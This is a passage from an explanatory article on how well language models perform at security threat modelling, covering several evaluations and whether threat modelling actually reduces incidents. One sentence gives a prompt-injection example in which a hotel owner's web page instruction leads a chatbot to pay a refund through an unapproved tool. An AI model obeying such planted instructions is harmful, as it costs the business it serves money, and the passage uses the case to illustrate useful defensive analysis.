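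The way researchers score a list of threats can greatly affect the results. *ACSE-Eval* (Munshi, Pathak and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 100 designs for systems on Amazon's cloud, for which security engineers had written threat models. The best recall was 98.7% for STRIDE but 49.9% for ATT&CK, MITRE's much more detailed catalogue of attacks. The measure appears to compare categories, and STRIDE has only six, so a model that named all six every time would get full marks without understanding any of the designs. The ATT&CK figure is therefore more informative. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact scores are a poor guide to current models, but the STRIDE measure has the same weakness whichever model is tested.

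#### Invented threats and model judges

Smaller models can fail at simpler tasks. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight fairly small models on sorting six threats to 5G mobile networks into STRIDE's categories. Some answers contained invented content or categories that don't exist, and others gave a label that contradicted the explanation. Models with extra training in security or telecommunications weren't consistently better. Six threats are too few for precise comparisons, though the small number let the researchers check every answer by hand. The results don't show how the largest models would perform. A company that wants to run a small model on its own computers to keep its designs private should test it first.

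Checking by hand is slow, so some researchers use language models as judges. *ThreatForest* (2026) describes a multi-agent system that draws attack trees and a panel of models that scores them. An independent judge from a different model family scored within one level of the panel on 97.6% of judgements. This is good evidence that the scoring is consistent, but a check by human experts was still to come. The paper acknowledges that both model families could share the same blind spots, and that the system could invent threats or attack steps that don't apply.

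According to a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, changes in wording that mean nothing to a person can dramatically alter a language model's behaviour, so anyone who builds a threat identification tool on one should also build tests for it. A team could, for example, describe the same system in three slightly different ways and compare the lists of threats.

A correct threat description may still be too vague to help. *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions* (Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti) proposes that a description should be specific to the system, identify the design flaw, suggest a remedy, and explain why the threat matters. "An attacker may inject malicious prompts" meets none of these criteria. "A hotel owner can put an instruction on his web page, and the chatbot may then pay him a refund because it can use the refund tool without approval" meets most of them,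 and a person can check it against the diagram.

On this evidence, a language model is worth using to supplement a human team's analysis. The team should write its own list of threats first, because people who start from a long, well-written list may stop looking for what is missing. The team can then add the model's suggestions, noting which part of the system each threat affects and what capability an attacker would need. If nobody can identify these, the threat is probably generic or invented.

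These evaluations mostly concern attacks. A high score on a list of security flaws is no evidence that a model would identify biased training data or the travel company's outdated refund policy.

### Does threat modelling prevent incidents?

None of these experiments measured whether the methods led to fewer or less harmful incidents, which would be the most important result. They counted threats on paper, usually for systems the participants would never run. Scandariato and colleagues noted in 2015 that Microsoft had never published figures on STRIDE's effectiveness, although people often credited the technique with improving Microsoft's products. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) reports that practitioners in earlier research agreed that threat analysis makes products more secure. Their opinion deserves some weight because they had seen the work firsthand,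 but people who have spent weeks on an analysis may want to believe it helped.

Simply comparing companies that do threat modelling with companies that don't wouldn't settle whether it works, because those that do probably also spend more on testing, training and monitoring. Better monitoring might even make these companies appear less safe, because they would detect incidents that others miss.

A controlled trial would avoid these problems but would have to be large. Suppose 10% of companies have a serious incident each year, and threat modelling halves that to 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about

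(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95) / 0.05² ≈ 431

companies in each group for a year. They would also have to persuade half of them to do without threat modelling.

A single organisation can more easily compare its register with its own incidents, but incidents alone can understate how much the register covered. Suppose a company faces 20 threats, each of which would cause one incident without a control. Its register lists ten of them, and its controls stop eight of those ten. The company then suffers 12 incidents, only two of which were in the register. A manager who looked only at the incidents would conclude that the register had covered 17% of the company's threats, when it had covered half of them and helped to prevent eight incidents. Better controls make the register look worse by this measure. The company should therefore also count the attacks and errors that its controls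 stopped, which requires controls that record what they block.
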